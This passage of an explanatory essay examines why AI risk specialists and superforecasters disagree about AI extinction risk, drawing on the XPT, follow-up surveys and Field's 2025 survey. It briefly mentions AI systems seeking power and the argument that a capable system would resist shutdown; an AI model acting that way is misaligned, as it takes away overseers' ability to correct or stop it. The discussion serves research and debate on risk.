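Resolving several cruxes together might narrow the gap more than resolving any one of them. If ten unrelated cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, the original gap would shrink by about 40%. Participants did not estimate the effect of combinations, and Karger knows of no good data on whether people can predict how they will react to news.

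The two sides also expected different developments to change their minds. Progress in alignment research mattered most to the worried group, and a war between major powers was also among the most important. The sceptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and signs of AI seeking power. Neither side expected to change its mind much because of AI's short-term economic effects or most advances in its capabilities, although people often argue about these.

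### How soon and how suddenly

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

The two groups also gave similar estimates of the danger over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being, and the worried group gave a 40% chance.

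The longer timescale alone doesn't fully explain the sceptics' low estimate, though. If their 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 20 times the 0.12% they gave. They must have expected most of the bad outcomes to stop short of extinction or permanent collapse, or to come later than an even spread implies.

A survey after the XPT points the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that cheap AI able to replace all human labour, or something just as transformative, had arrived by 2070:

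| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, with such AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, with such AI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Extending the deadline by a century reduced the ratio more than assuming that the technology existed did. The comparison is rough because the second and third questions did not require AI to be the cause.

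These numbers reflected different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from a very different reference class, what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The XPT's groups differed in a similar way. The experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, only 14 years later. Yet the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

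The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they worried much more. The worried group gave such arguments more weight. Neither habit is clearly a bias. Long chains of theory are often wrong, but someone who waits for a clear demonstration will be too late if the first one is the disaster.

The sceptics were still concerned about AI risk. One said, "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the XPT, both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the threats.

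### Who becomes a specialist

People who already fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, so specialists might give high estimates even if their work taught them nothing. The XPT's figures for nuclear war fit this idea. The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%, and the ratio for AI was close to that, at eight. If films about killer robots were the main cause of the AI gap, the nuclear gap would probably be smaller.

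Specialists may give higher estimates than superforecasters because they know more, or because they spend their days thinking about how things go wrong. But both groups put the risk from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004%. Past records provide a base rate for some of these risks, which leaves less room for differences in knowledge or temperament to affect the estimates.

People in the XPT who feared AI also tended to fear pathogens and nuclear weapons. This could be plain pessimism, but Karger sees other possible explanations. Someone who thinks governments respond badly to emergencies has good reason to raise all three estimates, as does someone who expects AI to help people make pathogens or to destabilise relations between nuclear powers. The correlation shows that a general outlook affects people's estimates, but not whether the pessimists or the optimists have the better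 outlook.

Selection affected the superforecasters too. Three of them told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they would rather reduce a risk than spend 50 hours forecasting it. If so, the real gap between the two groups is wider than the gap in the XPT results.

Personality may also play a part. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics in the 2023 project met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which suggests that they were more conscientious, although nobody gave them a personality test.

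### Familiarity with safety research

If specialists worry because of what they know, people who know less should worry less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found that the least worried were the least familiar with concepts like instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

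Respondents also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | People in industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

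Differences in knowledge could explain the pattern. A researcher who has never come across the argument that a capable system would resist shutdown may think an off switch would solve any problem.

Selection could equally well explain why people who know more AI safety terms worry more about AI risk, because people who find the subject silly do not read about it. Some of the survey's terms, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", are also jargon from a particular community. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are more likely to be Catholic, but that is not evidence for or against the doctrine. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance.

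The survey is too small to add much to the argument. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied. About ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from one fellowship programme.

The sceptics in the 2023 project studied the case for concern for weeks and remained unconvinced, so ignorance of it cannot explain their low estimates. Ignorance may still explain the low estimates of researchers who have never looked into it.

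### Colleagues and employers

One of the most informative questions for both groups in the 2023 project was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects trust. If people whose judgement you respect become more worried, they have probably learned something. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group can hold the same view long after the evidence has changed.

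Both groups are vulnerable to this kind of conformity. AI risk specialists often work with people who share their fears, which would raise their estimates. Superforecasters compare forecasts with one another, and a dramatic prediction that fails could damage their reputation for accuracy, so they would tend to give lower estimates. Nobody has measured either effect.

Employers' interests are just as hard to identify. An AI company benefits if its staff believe its product is safe, and may also benefit if customers believe the product is powerful enough to be dangerous. An organisation working to reduce AI risk would struggle to raise money if its researchers concluded that the risk was tiny.

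In Field's survey, people in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, as one would expect if their employers influenced their views. They were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, which does not fit that explanation. The survey included only about 18 people from industry. Their lower concern could also reflect who takes these jobs, since people who were never worried about AI may be more willing to build it.

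### The evidence of error in each group

Some of the errors that people allege have much better support than others:

| Group | Demonstrated | Plausible | Only alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Estimates that depend enormously on the question's format | Too much weight on repeated warnings | Estimates that come mainly from films |
| AI researchers | A higher estimate for one route to extinction than for all routes | Estimates that are too low because of unfamiliar arguments | Complacency that comes from employers' interests |
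| AI risk specialists | Overestimates of how worried other people are | Conformity, and too much trust in detailed scenarios | Fear that comes from science fiction |
| Superforecasters | Forecasts of AI progress that were too low | Too much trust in slow change | Failure to understand the case for concern |

The entry for specialists under "Demonstrated" comes from the XPT participants who believed most strongly in AI risk, and they may not all have been specialists. The XPT's AI experts also underestimated AI progress, though by less than the superforecasters did.

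None of the demonstrated errors comes close to explaining why one group in the 2023 project ended at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The sceptics may have put too much trust in change being slow, or the other group may have relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments that are wrong. Either mistake could explain much of the gap, but establishing either would require knowing how dangerous AI is.
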